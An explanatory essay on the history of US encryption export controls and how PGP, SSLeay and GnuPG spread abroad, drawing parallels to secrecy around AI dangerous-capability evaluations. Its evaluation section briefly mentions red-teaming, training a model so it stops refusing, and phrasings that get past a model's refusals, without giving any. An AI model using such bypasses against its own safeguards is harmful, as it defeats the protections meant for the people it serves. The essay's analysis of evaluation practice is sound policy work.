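# What the collapse of US encryption export controls implies for AI evaluation secrecy

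## What were the encryption export controls, and what can be secret about an AI evaluation?

From the early Cold War until the end of the 1990s, the United States restricted the export of encryption, the scrambling of information so that only its intended readers can understand it. US regulations listed encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, so companies needed government approval to sell it abroad. For much of the 1990s, mass-market software could get that approval easily only if its encryption was weak enough to break. But good encryption algorithms had been in print since the 1970s, and foreign programmers were already using them. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 1999 and 2000.

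In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two artificial intelligence (AI) models from Anthropic. It has also classified a benchmark (a standard test) of how well AI models can hack. As with encryption, officials who try to contain knowledge of what AI models can do face the difficulty that copies cost almost nothing and other people may make the same discoveries independently. How much we can learn from the encryption controls depends on what each set of restrictions covers.

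### Encryption and its published algorithms

An encryption algorithm is a procedure for turning readable text into apparent gibberish and back again. It uses a key, a string of binary digits (bits), and a different key gives a different result from the same message. Users can therefore publish the algorithm as long as they keep the key secret.

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), part of a study that Congress ordered. Then businesses began to need encryption too. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, proposed a standard algorithm that IBM had developed. NSA had recommended changes, and the key had shrunk from 128 bits to 56, so critics suspected that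 the algorithm had been deliberately weakened. Some of NSA's other changes appear to have made it stronger.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) set out every mathematical step of the DES algorithm, and a government office sold copies. Although the algorithm was public, the same booklet carried a notice that devices implementing it, and technical data about them, had to comply with export regulations.

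DES is a secret-key system, so the sender and receiver must exchange a shared key beforehand, by courier for example. This becomes unworkable on a large network. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) pointed out that *n* users form (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, so a thousand people who all want to talk privately need 499,500 keys. The paper proposed public-key encryption, in which each user has two related keys, one for scrambling messages and one for unscrambling them, and nobody can feasibly compute the second from the first. Each user publishes the first key in a directory. Anyone can use it to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the second key can read the result, so strangers can communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

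Diffie and Hellman described designing such a system as a largely open problem. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman presented a working one, named RSA after their initials, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1977). Products commonly combine the two kinds of encryption, using a public-key method to agree on a secret key and a faster secret-key algorithm to encrypt the message.

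NSA made some effort to slow this research. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order did not last. From 1980, cryptographers could submit papers to the agency for voluntary review before publication. The National Research Council recorded that by 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes.

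### How key length decides strength

If an algorithm has no flaw, an attacker can still try every key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so there are 2^*k* possible keys of *k* bits. Strong encryption has so many that nobody can try them all. The table gives the time for a complete search at two speeds. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Search at 100 billion keys an hour | Search at 100 billion keys a second |
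|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 82 years | 8 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years | 10^20 years |

Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, reached the slower speed in early 1997. Dorothy Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (1997) reports that he used 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, after searching about a third of the possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, had already recovered a 40-bit key from a message in Netscape's "secure" mode after eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Months later, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single graphics computer worth $83,000.

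A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key, which would have kept the MIT student's machine busy for some 2,700 years. But that figure overstates the strength of DES, because a wealthy attacker could build special hardware. Denning cites a 1993 design by Michael Wiener for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours, though nobody had built it when she wrote. She also gives NSA's estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would take ten minutes to find a 40-bit key and a year and three months to find a 56-bit one. So in the mid-1990s a determined student could break a 40-bit key but not a 56-bit key, which a government plausibly could. A 128-bit key is long enough that faster hardware makes no practical difference.

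DES users were not limited to 56 bits either, because anyone with the published algorithm could run it three times in succession with different keys, a method called Triple DES. According to a Federal Register notice (1999), US standards officials had counted on Triple DES as the way to add security when 56 bits were no longer enough.

### The government's reasons and the munitions list

US law did not limit the use of encryption at home. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by the trade lawyers Altman and McGlone (1996), explained that export control was therefore NSA's only effective means of limiting the encryption used abroad. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the controls had two main purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption and so prolong signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications.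 The second was to monitor the industry, since a firm that wanted an export licence had to show the government its product in detail. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run whatever they did.

In public, the government put more weight on crime and terrorism. President Clinton said in November 1996 that encryption products abroad could "jeopardize our foreign policy and national security interests" and could threaten the safety of US citizens if used by international criminal organisations. *Encryption*, the Commerce Department's later review of its own controls, said that terrorists and drug smugglers could use such products to hide their communications, and warned that the government would lose access to vital information as the products spread.

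Two bodies of law governed encryption exports. The State Department kept the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act, and the list covered software able to maintain the "secrecy or confidentiality of information". The Commerce Department kept a separate list under the Export Administration Act for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters much preferred to deal with Commerce. According to the National Research Council, the State Department could take as long as it liked, refuse on broad grounds of national interest and avoid review by the courts, whereas Commerce had 120 days, needed specific grounds and had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable product existed outside the country. The State Department relied almost entirely on NSA's advice about encryption, according to Altman and McGlone.

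Over time the State Department let certain products move to the Commerce list. Cash machines and other banking equipment could move regardless of key length, as could products that only checked a user's identity or showed whether someone had altered a message. In 1992 an agreement with the Software Publishers Association let some mass-market software move too. A program qualified if it used RC2 or RC4, two algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, with a key of no more than 40 bits. Users could not be able to lengthen the key, and the applicant had to encrypt a sample text from the State Department to prove that the program worked as described. The department announced these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without public comment.

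People called software of this kind export-grade encryption. Netscape offered 128-bit keys in the domestic version of its browser and 40-bit keys in the export version. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and found none; its best guess was that the number was a political compromise. Stronger products could still be exported under individual licences, which the State Department usually granted to banks and to firms under US control.

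### The 1996 transfer and the bargain over key recovery

On 30 December 1996, commercial encryption left the munitions list entirely, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) placed it under the Commerce Department. In a memorandum printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), Clinton justified the move by citing the growing legitimate use of encryption and the market's importance to the US economy. Under the memorandum that accompanied *Executive Order 13026* (1996), the products were to return to the munitions list, where the law allowed, if a future statute could not maintain adequate controls.

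The transfer changed less than it appeared to, and the Bureau of Export Administration itself described it as a continuity of controls. Exporting encryption to any country except Canada still required a licence unless an exception applied. The Justice Department gained a say in licensing, and the usual duty to consider foreign availability did not apply. The new element was a bargain over key recovery, a design that lets authorities obtain the key to encrypted data through a third party or a built-in mechanism.

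In one common form of key recovery, the program encrypts each message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key under a second, "recovery" key and attaches the result to the message. Whoever holds the recovery key can decrypt the message key and then the message. This was useful to companies, because an employee who loses a key can lock the firm out of its own files. The government wanted much more, and its 1996 rule required a key-recovery product's encryption to stay inoperable until officials could recover the key under legal authority and without the user's knowledge. The agents who held the keys had to produce them within two hours of a lawful request, and their staff had to pass a check of criminal and credit records or hold a security clearance.

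Firms that accepted these terms could export encryption of any key length to all but seven countries after a single review. From 1 January 1997 to 31 December 1998, firms that were not ready could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they filed a business plan for developing or marketing recoverable products and showed progress every six months. A 40-bit mass-market program required no such plan and could clear review in seven working days.

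An earlier form of key recovery had already failed. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with a classified algorithm and a spare key for the government, and almost every written comment on the proposed standard opposed it. In September 1998 the administration also stopped requiring exporters to commit to key recovery, and 56-bit products could go to nearly all destinations after one review, according to *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

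By the 1998 fiscal year, the Commerce Department rarely denied encryption licences. It received 1,753 applications, approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the rest without action, according to *Encryption*. These figures leave out products that firms decided not to build or not to submit, and a licensing system can have much of its effect through those decisions.

### Four things under one name

"Encryption" in these rules covered things that differ a good deal in how easily a government can hold them back.

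Export regulations generally don't cover information that is already public. The 1996 rule kept this "published exclusion" for written technical information, so a journal article on the DES or RSA algorithm needed no licence.

Source code is an algorithm written as a program that people can read and a computer can translate into a working form. The Bureau of Export Administration did not apply the exclusion for published material to encryption source code. Code on a diskette or a website remained controlled even if it was already publicly available, but the same code printed in a book did not, though the bureau reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could read. To put code online lawfully, a site's owner had to take approved precautions, such as checking that each requesting computer was in the United States. The e-mail encryption program PGP was already available around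 the world by then. The bureau justified the rule by saying that it controlled software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any information the software might convey.

Officials were most lenient about finished products, which run but are hard to modify. When the State Department moved a program to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the executable version and kept the source code on the munitions list.

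The last item, technical help, involves no object. US persons needed a licence to train or assist foreigners if they intended to help someone abroad develop or manufacture encryption that the rule would control. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself prove that intent, even with foreigners present.

The general regulations also counted releasing controlled technology or software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The 1996 rule for encryption software was narrower and counted a transfer as an export only if the code left the country or went to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign state.

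### What an AI evaluation can keep secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators typically start with a harm and break it into tasks they can score, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, because a careless test can make a capable model look harmless. They may give it software tools, allow many attempts, or train it further so that it stops refusing. Finally, they compare its score with the threshold at which a developer or government has decided to act. Other testers attack the safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a released model from helping with such tasks.

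This work uses and produces several kinds of evaluation knowledge, and the case for secrecy differs from one to the next.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Why someone might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A program with a planted flaw for the model to find | Models may train on published items, and the score then stops measuring ability |
| Methods for drawing out ability | Prompts, tools and extra training that raise performance | They can raise performance for an attacker too |
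| Scores | The share of hacking tasks that a model completes | They show attackers which model is worth using or stealing |
| Thresholds | The score that triggers a delay in release | A developer could aim to land just below it |
| Harmful outputs | Working attack code that a model wrote during a test | Anyone who obtains it can use it |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | A form of words that gets past a model's refusals | It works until the developer repairs the fault |

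Attack code, like encryption software, does something when a computer runs it. A score is only a fact, so the 1996 rationale for controlling encryption software, its functional capacity, would not apply. Outsiders with access to a model can also write their own test and obtain a score, even if the official one stays classified.

How far outsiders can do so depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for suspicious testing or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can take that access back.

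Model weights are what an evaluation tests, rather than evaluation knowledge, and whoever holds them can run the model without knowing how it scored. In that respect they resemble the finished encryption product. Controls on weights still raise the question, as controls on encryption software did, of whether export law can contain a file that is easy to copy and that a foreign developer may be able to match.

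## How did strong encryption spread abroad while its export was restricted?

Strong encryption spread abroad in the 1990s through leakage, in which copies of restricted programs got out, and through independent creation, in which foreign programmers wrote equivalents. Some products involved both. A government may be able to limit leakage by watching websites and prosecuting people who send copies out, but those measures don't prevent independent creation, because a foreign programmer needs only a published description of the algorithm.

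### How PGP got out

Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote the first version of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, in the first half of 1991. He was in a hurry because a bill before the Senate included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read the traffic. Zimmermann told a court in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal. The resolution failed shortly after he released the program.

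Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled sending PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991 so they could upload it. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider available to political activists all over the world. Kelly Goen put it on bulletin boards around the United States and on Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose computers relayed messages to one another. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann had never posted to a newsgroup and thought the label controlled where the message went, but it was only advisory and did little to keep the message in the country.

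This was the simplest form of leakage. Export law applied only when a copy crossed the border, and by then hundreds of people might have had copies they could send abroad. To prevent this, the government would have had to stop Americans from publishing the program within the United States.

The first PGP ran only on MS-DOS and used a secret-key algorithm that Zimmermann had designed himself. *A Short History of the GNU Privacy Guard* (Koch, 2007) ranks that algorithm as the program's worst flaw. Volunteers soon offered to repair and extend PGP, and version 2.0 came out in Amsterdam and New Zealand on 3 September 1992. *PGP 2.0 Announcement* (Lankester, 1992) credits the new version to a team of engineers in Europe and New Zealand, with "design guidance" from Zimmermann. They had replaced his algorithm with IDEA, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and added compression routines by French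 programmers. The program could display its messages in six languages besides English.

The reason Lankester gave for doing the work abroad was the US patent on RSA, not export law. The patent's holders had threatened to sue Zimmermann if he distributed PGP again, and the patent had no force in other countries. The team was also less foreign than the announcement implied. In a note added later to a 1995 book preface, Zimmermann said that Hal Finney had also worked on version 2.0. He had left Finney's name out at the time because Finney lived in the United States, where he could be prosecuted.

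Zimmermann also says in that preface, *Author's preface to the book* (1995), that very little of his original code was left in PGP. The surviving code was mostly routines for arithmetic on very large numbers. The leak had given foreign programmers a design and a working example several years before they might have produced their own, but they did much of the later work themselves.

The next international version of PGP relied far more on leaked code. In May 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began distributing a free US version that settled the patent dispute, and its later releases fixed many faults. Users abroad disliked the restrictions that came with these versions, including one that made new messages unreadable to older copies of PGP. Ståle Schumacher, a programmer in Norway, therefore released an international edition that September. In *Pretty Good Privacy version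 2.6.i*, Schumacher (1994) wrote that he took all the source files of MIT's version 2.6.1, added one file from an older PGP and changed a handful of lines. He said that somebody had "exported illegally" most of the code, but that anyone could lawfully use it once it was abroad.

### The investigation of Zimmermann

The US Customs Service took an interest in Zimmermann shortly after version 2.0 appeared, and the criminal investigation lasted three years. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour. According to Zimmermann's declaration, they questioned him without a lawyer despite his repeated requests for one. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that he maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet. This is consistent with his later account that his friends posted it.

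On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's office in San Jose announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the Usenet posting, but declined to say why. Zimmermann's lead defence lawyer, Dubois (1996), speculated in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that either posting software on a US site was not an export or the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that anyone who did it would probably be prosecuted.

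A conviction could have frightened other American programmers, and Zimmermann's silence about Finney suggests that the investigation alone had some of that effect. But a conviction could not have taken PGP out of circulation. Zimmermann thought the case had made the program more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour and much press coverage. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999) reports that by the end of the decade, a public site at the Australian Defence Force Academy had been offering the international version for years.

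### The scanned books

While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann tried to export PGP lawfully, as a printed book. The controls on source code did not cover printed books, and he reasoned that the government would find it politically hard to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* for export, but not a diskette of the source code printed in it. So the MIT Press typeset all of PGP 2.6.2 in a font that a scanner could read.

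In January 1995 the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was outside its controls. When no reply came, it wrote again, giving the department ten days to answer before it went ahead. The book came out in March at $55. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and NSA could not agree on an answer. Koch writes that the international edition of PGP 2 came from scans of this book, but Schumacher had released his international edition from leaked code months before the book was printed.

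Large-scale scanning began in 1997 with PGP 5.0, a product of Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020) describes how he and two of the firm's lawyers came up with the idea of printing the complete source code in OCR-B, a typeface designed for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned images into text. The code filled 12 books and more than 6,000 pages, according to the project's own description, reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). More than 70 people from across Europe worked on the books for over 1,000 hours. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a proofreader using the pseudonym Antonomasia (1997) put the number of volunteers at about 80.

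The work was tedious because a single wrong character may stop a program from running or make it run incorrectly. The OCR software was designed for ordinary language, so it misread the fragment "*bn" as "*ten". It also could not detect how many spaces followed a tab. PGP Inc. had printed checksums, short codes calculated from the text that reveal copying errors, but the scanner sometimes misread those too. According to *Re: New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997), each volunteer took 100 pages and needed no scanner, only a computer that could run the checking program. The organisers wanted volunteers from outside the United States. About 20 people finished the last pages at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands in August and uploaded the result.

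The second time was much easier. Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University in the Netherlands and Schumacher converted PGP 5.5 between Christmas 1997 and 5 January 1998. In a message circulated in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998), Nijssen said that scanning and correcting 5,000 pages had taken roughly 100 hours. A document feeder now supplied the scanner with 50 sheets at a time. PGP Inc. had also improved the books by adding visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and had written a repair program for the scanner's typical mistakes. Correcting 100 pages took Nijssen and Schumacher between half an hour and four hours.

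Nijssen said the project had received no special help from the company and would not have accepted any. Under the 1996 rules, an American who helped produce the foreign version might have needed a licence, so everything the project used had to be in the books. The books gave foreigners an exact copy of American code, so nobody abroad had to invent anything. Like the leak of PGP 2.6.1, this was copying, but it was legal, so the project could advertise PGP 5.0i as the first version that was fully lawful outside the United States.

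To close this route, the government would have had to license the export of books, and printed matter has particularly strong protection under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Price, an architect at Network Associates, which bought PGP Inc., said the cost of a source-code book of more than 7,000 pages was trivial for a normal company but too much for a one-person business.

### Programs written from public descriptions

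In April 1995 Eric Young, an Australian programmer, began writing a free version of Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), Netscape's system for encrypting traffic between a browser and a website. He called the library SSLeay, after his initials, and by August it had been available for a month or two. In *Re: SSLeay*, Young (1995) said that he had written all the code himself from publicly available material, mostly outside working hours. The library included the encryption algorithms DES, RSA, IDEA and RC4 and could communicate with Netscape's own products. His colleague Tim Hudson added it to web browsers, web servers and other internet programs.

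Young wrote SSLeay's code independently, without needing an exported American program. He already had his own DES code, and the RSA method was public and unpatented in Australia. RC4 is less clear-cut because it belonged to RSA Data Security. McLellan notes that reverse-engineered versions had appeared anonymously on the internet, so Young's "publicly available material" may have included a description of RC4 that its owner never meant to release.

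SSLeay also helped restore strong encryption to American products. In 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser with the encryption removed. Young and Hudson led a team that restored full-strength SSL overnight and called the result Cryptozilla. Another Australian, Farrell McKay, wrote Fortify, which exploited a design weakness in Netscape's export browser to raise its encryption to full strength. Another add-on, SafePassage, worked with both Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. Denning explains that it sat between the 40-bit browser and the website and handled the 128-bit encryption itself. In these cases the American firm lawfully exported nearly the whole product, and foreigners supplied only the part that US law restricted.

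When Young and Hudson left for other work in 1998, a new group took over the free code and released it on 23 December as OpenSSL. The OpenSSL project's *Celebrating 20 years of OpenSSL* (2018) records that its founders imported two public versions of SSLeay and one unreleased version. McLellan pointed out at the time that Americans could not lawfully take part in such an international project.

GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG), a free replacement for PGP, had a similar origin. The GNU project, an American free-software effort, had listed a PGP replacement among its needs for years. Koch, the German programmer who wrote GnuPG, says work could not start until the broad US patents on public-key encryption expired in April and August 1997. Export law then determined where the work took place. That September, Richard Stallman, the GNU project's founder, told programmers at a meeting in Aachen that US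 arms rules kept Americans from writing such software even abroad, and asked Europeans to write it.

Koch started with two published descriptions of PGP's message format. Writing code to read the messages "turned out to be easy", so he then wrote code to create them. He used Elgamal and Blowfish, two unpatented algorithms, in place of RSA and IDEA, and released a barely working version on 20 December 1997. He wrote the program independently, although it relied on a format that PGP had made popular. PGP 5 had no published format, and copyright made reverse engineering impractical. This stopped being a problem when Zimmermann and a colleague asked the internet's standards body to publish a common format, OpenPGP.

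To stop Young or Koch, the United States needed their governments' help. Australia was a close intelligence partner, but its export rules covered encryption on physical media and not software sent over the internet. In June 1998 an Australian defence official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under the country's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. McLellan reports that a newspaper columnist ridiculed the idea and that the communications minister described encryption as a commercial opportunity for Australian companies. The German government decided in 1999 to leave strong encryption unregulated, and its economics ministry paid for a Windows version of GnuPG. According to Koch, the United States urged Germany to reconsider, without success.

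### Companies that worked abroad

Volunteers could give their programs away without explaining where each line had come from, but an American company that wanted to sell foreign-made encryption had a harder task. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that the export rules also covered foreign products that contained controlled US code. The rules covered technical help from Americans too, so a firm could not simply send its source code to an overseas office or send an engineer to fix a fault there.

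C2Net, a Californian company, had its encryption developed overseas from the start. Its main product was Stronghold, a commercial version of the free Apache web server that used SSLeay. According to Inf's Lair (2017), a programmer's blog, developers in Europe and Australia wrote Stronghold, and no other commercial web server offered strong encryption worldwide. Young and Hudson both worked for C2Net in 1998. The company still had to pay for the RSA patent, which expired in 2000.

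RSA Data Security had bought foreign code some years earlier, when it used Young's fast version of DES in the toolkit it sold to American software developers. In January 1999 it opened a branch in Brisbane centred on Young and Hudson. Linux Today's excerpt from a *Wired* report says the company wanted both to get round the export limits and to secure the two men's services. This time it had asked the US government first, and the Commerce Department's condition was that no US technology or personnel be involved in making the product.

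According to McLellan, who was a consultant to RSA's parent company but said he had no inside knowledge of the deal, Young and Hudson spent months satisfying American examiners. Young rewrote from scratch any part of SSLeay for which he could not document a non-American source. He rebuilt RC4 from conference proceedings held in libraries around the world, because an anonymous posting could not prove where the algorithm had come from. McLellan says RSA's engineers then produced the original American code to show that Young had written his differently, and other Australian cryptographers vouched that the public material was sufficient.

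Officials in both countries eventually accepted the new library as wholly Australian, and Australia licensed its sale to all but a few "pariah" states. Independent creation was therefore a legal defence, but a company had to be able to prove it. McLellan mentions that Sun Microsystems tried to challenge the controls through a Russian subsidiary and implies that it gained little.

The government could make offshore development slow and awkward by insisting on this separation, but it could not forbid the work without claiming authority over foreigners who used no American code. The customers still got encryption that was too strong to be licensed for export from the US.

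### What the published algorithm left undone

Fourteen years passed between the publication of RSA and the first release of PGP. The hardest intellectual problem was solved once RSA was published, but someone still had to turn the mathematics into a working program that people could use and had reason to trust.

Errors in the code could make a good algorithm worthless. A program must choose its keys at random, because an attacker who can predict the choice does not have to try every possible key. Denning reports that Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found they could recover Netscape's keys in under a minute, whatever the key length, because the program had not chosen them randomly enough. She also quotes the founder of AccessData, a company that recovers locked files, who said it succeeded with about 80 to 85 per cent of mass-market commercial applications. Foreign access to strong algorithms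 thus harmed NSA less than it might seem, at least while products contained such mistakes.

Programmers abroad had to learn to avoid them, and open source code helped because others could inspect and reuse it. The day after Koch announced his first version, Peter Gutmann, the New Zealander who had helped release PGP 2.0, offered him tested code for generating random numbers. Even so, GnuPG did not reach version 1.0 until September 1999, 21 months after Koch's first release.

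Making encryption usable took further work. SSLeay gave programmers the necessary functions, but the *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* described the documentation as "fairly light" and told them to read through the code. Most people could benefit only after someone like Hudson built the library into a browser or server. PGP users had to create keys, exchange them and keep them safe, and Zimmermann's team spent much of the 15 months before version 2.0 working on key management.

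Part of the difficulty was knowing whose key was whose. An impostor can publish a key under somebody else's name and read the messages that people encrypt with it. PGP let users sign each other's keys, so that strangers could rely on someone they both knew. SSL used certificates, in which a recognised organisation states that a key belongs to a particular website. In 1995 Young noted that SSLeay could work with Netscape's products if it had a certificate signed by Netscape. Netscape, an American company, still decided for a time which websites its browser would trust, even though Young, an Australian, could write the encryption without American help.

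Users also had to trust the program itself. When PGP 5.5 appeared abroad so quickly, Camphausen asked how two people had managed it, because the answer affected the credibility of the international version. Nijssen replied in detail for the same reason. Companies could sell such assurance. According to McLellan, RSA could charge a premium in Japan and elsewhere in Asia for its implementation of DES, although anyone could have written their own from the published standard.

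## How did the US government treat evidence that encryption was already available abroad?

An export control does little good if foreign customers can buy an equivalent product elsewhere. For most civilian goods, US law therefore let exporters argue that a control had become pointless. In November 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from this rule, six weeks before encryption moved to the export list where the rule would have applied.

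### The test in the Export Administration Act

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* barred the President from controlling goods that buyers could get freely from other countries in significant quantities and of comparable quality, unless there was adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security or foreign policy. It required the Commerce Department to keep foreign availability under review, and intelligence agencies to share what they knew about it as far as they could without exposing their sources and methods.

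At first, the Export Administration Act of 1979 did not treat an exporter's uncorroborated claim that a product was available abroad as sufficient evidence. Later amendments required the Commerce Secretary to accept a written claim supported by reasonable evidence, unless reliable evidence contradicted it. This evidence could include foreign manufacturers' catalogues and brochures, trade-press articles, photographs and eyewitness statements. It had to show that the foreign product was of comparable quality, and that enough of it was available to make the US licence requirement ineffective. An exporter's claim could succeed even if the other country had its own export controls, provided the Secretary found that those controls did not work.

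The Secretary had four months to decide on a claim and another month to publish the result. If the department missed the publication deadline, it could no longer require a licence for the product. If the claim succeeded, the department generally had to drop the licence requirement for that product and for similar, less capable ones. A successful claim about 56-bit encryption software could therefore have removed the requirement for weaker software too.

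The President could temporarily overrule a successful claim on national-security grounds. He had to publish his reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to cut off the supply. If the product was still available after six months, the licence requirement ended. He could extend this deadline by twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks were progressing and that lifting the control would harm national security. For foreign-policy controls, the government had six months to win other countries' cooperation. After that, the Secretary had to approve licences for goods available abroad in sufficient quantity and comparable quality.

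None of this helped exporters of strong encryption while it was on the munitions list. The National Research Council noted that the State Department could consider or ignore foreign availability for items on that list.

### What Executive Order 13026 changed

The move to the Commerce list would have given those exporters the test for the first time, but Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), prevented this. In the order, Clinton found that exporting encryption could do harm even if foreign suppliers already offered, or seemed to offer, something comparable. He also found that nobody could disclose the facts about foreign availability, or put them before a court, without "revealing or implicating classified information".

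On that basis, the order stopped the Act's foreign-availability provisions from applying to encryption products leaving the munitions list. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability when deciding on a licence or removing controls from a particular product, but did not have to act on it. The order also stated that it created no right to judicial review.

Clinton could do this without a vote in Congress partly because the Act had lapsed. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996) notes that it expired in August 1994. The government was running the export system on emergency powers, and the foreign-availability test was in force only because an earlier executive order had continued it.

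### Was the secrecy justified?

Suppose an American company claimed that a German encryption program was as good as its own and submitted the German brochure as evidence, but NSA had found a flaw that let it read anything the German program encrypted. If the Commerce Department rejected the claim because the German program was weak, it would warn the program's users to switch and its maker to fix the flaw. If it accepted the claim, it would allow the export of a strong American product based on a comparison the government knew to be false.

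Even if the government had withheld its reasons for each decision, the pattern of acceptances and rejections would over time have suggested which foreign products NSA could read. That intelligence would have lost its value once the products' users found out. (A published score on the classified AI hacking benchmark could similarly show attackers which model is worth stealing.) Encryption products did have exploitable flaws, as the predictable keys in Netscape's browser had shown.

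The order could also be defended without relying on secrets. If American firms could export browsers and word processors with strong encryption built in, it would reach many people who would never have looked for a foreign encryption program. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce Department's under secretary for export matters, told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that the overwhelming majority of general-purpose software with encryption was American, and that customers chose it for its main function and not for its encryption. So from NSA's point of view, exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. But the Act already left room for this argument, because a claim succeeded only if foreign supply made the control ineffective. The government could have replied that the control was meant to slow the general use of encryption, and that a few specialist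 products abroad did not defeat that purpose.

The main objection to the order is that it removed the only procedure that could force the government to admit that a control had stopped working. An exporter could present many foreign products and the Secretary would have no duty to respond. The officials who wanted the control would also judge whether it worked, using evidence that outsiders could not examine. Clinton could instead have accepted the test and overruled successful claims. He would then have had to publish reasons and costs, negotiate with other governments, and give up the control within 18 months if the talks failed. The order imposed none of these obligations and had no end date.

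The Act protected intelligence sources and methods, and did not require NSA to publish its codebreaking. It also let the President submit parts of his reports to Congress on foreign-policy controls in classified form. A congressional committee could have examined the evidence about foreign products in private.

The National Research Council had rejected a broader claim of secrecy earlier in 1996. According to *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, the council found classified information "not particularly relevant" to the debate over encryption policy. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes the council's view that public consensus and government secrecy about private-sector security are "largely incompatible". The panel included a former deputy director of the NSA, so its view is hard to dismiss as naive. But the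 panel was discussing national policy, while the order dealt with facts about foreign products, and secrecy about such facts is easier to defend.

NSA had a good reason to withhold what it knew about particular products, but that reason does not explain why the government should also be exempt from the deadlines and from the duty to estimate what a control cost American companies. The reason is also weaker for programs such as SSLeay and the international version of PGP, because anyone could inspect their source code, although NSA might have known of flaws that others had missed.

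### How many foreign products were there?

The best-known count, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999), identified 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used Triple DES, IDEA, Blowfish, RC5 or CAST-128, all of which allow longer keys than the 56 bits of DES. The number with strong encryption was probably higher, because this list of algorithms leaves out RC4, which some of the products used with 128-bit keys.

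The researchers, at George Washington University and a company laboratory, started from a database of 656 foreign products that the American security firm Trusted Information Systems had built between 1993 and 1997. In three weeks they found 149 more, mainly by searching the web, but also by appealing for information on mailing lists and newsgroups and by reading trade magazines and buyers' guides. They expected to find many more with more time.

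The total may have been too high, since Hoffman and colleagues spent only part of their effort updating old entries and may have kept products that were no longer sold. The increase of 149 includes both new products and older ones that earlier searches had missed. A company with several products was counted several times. The survey found 512 foreign companies in the business, including firms that only distributed other companies' products.

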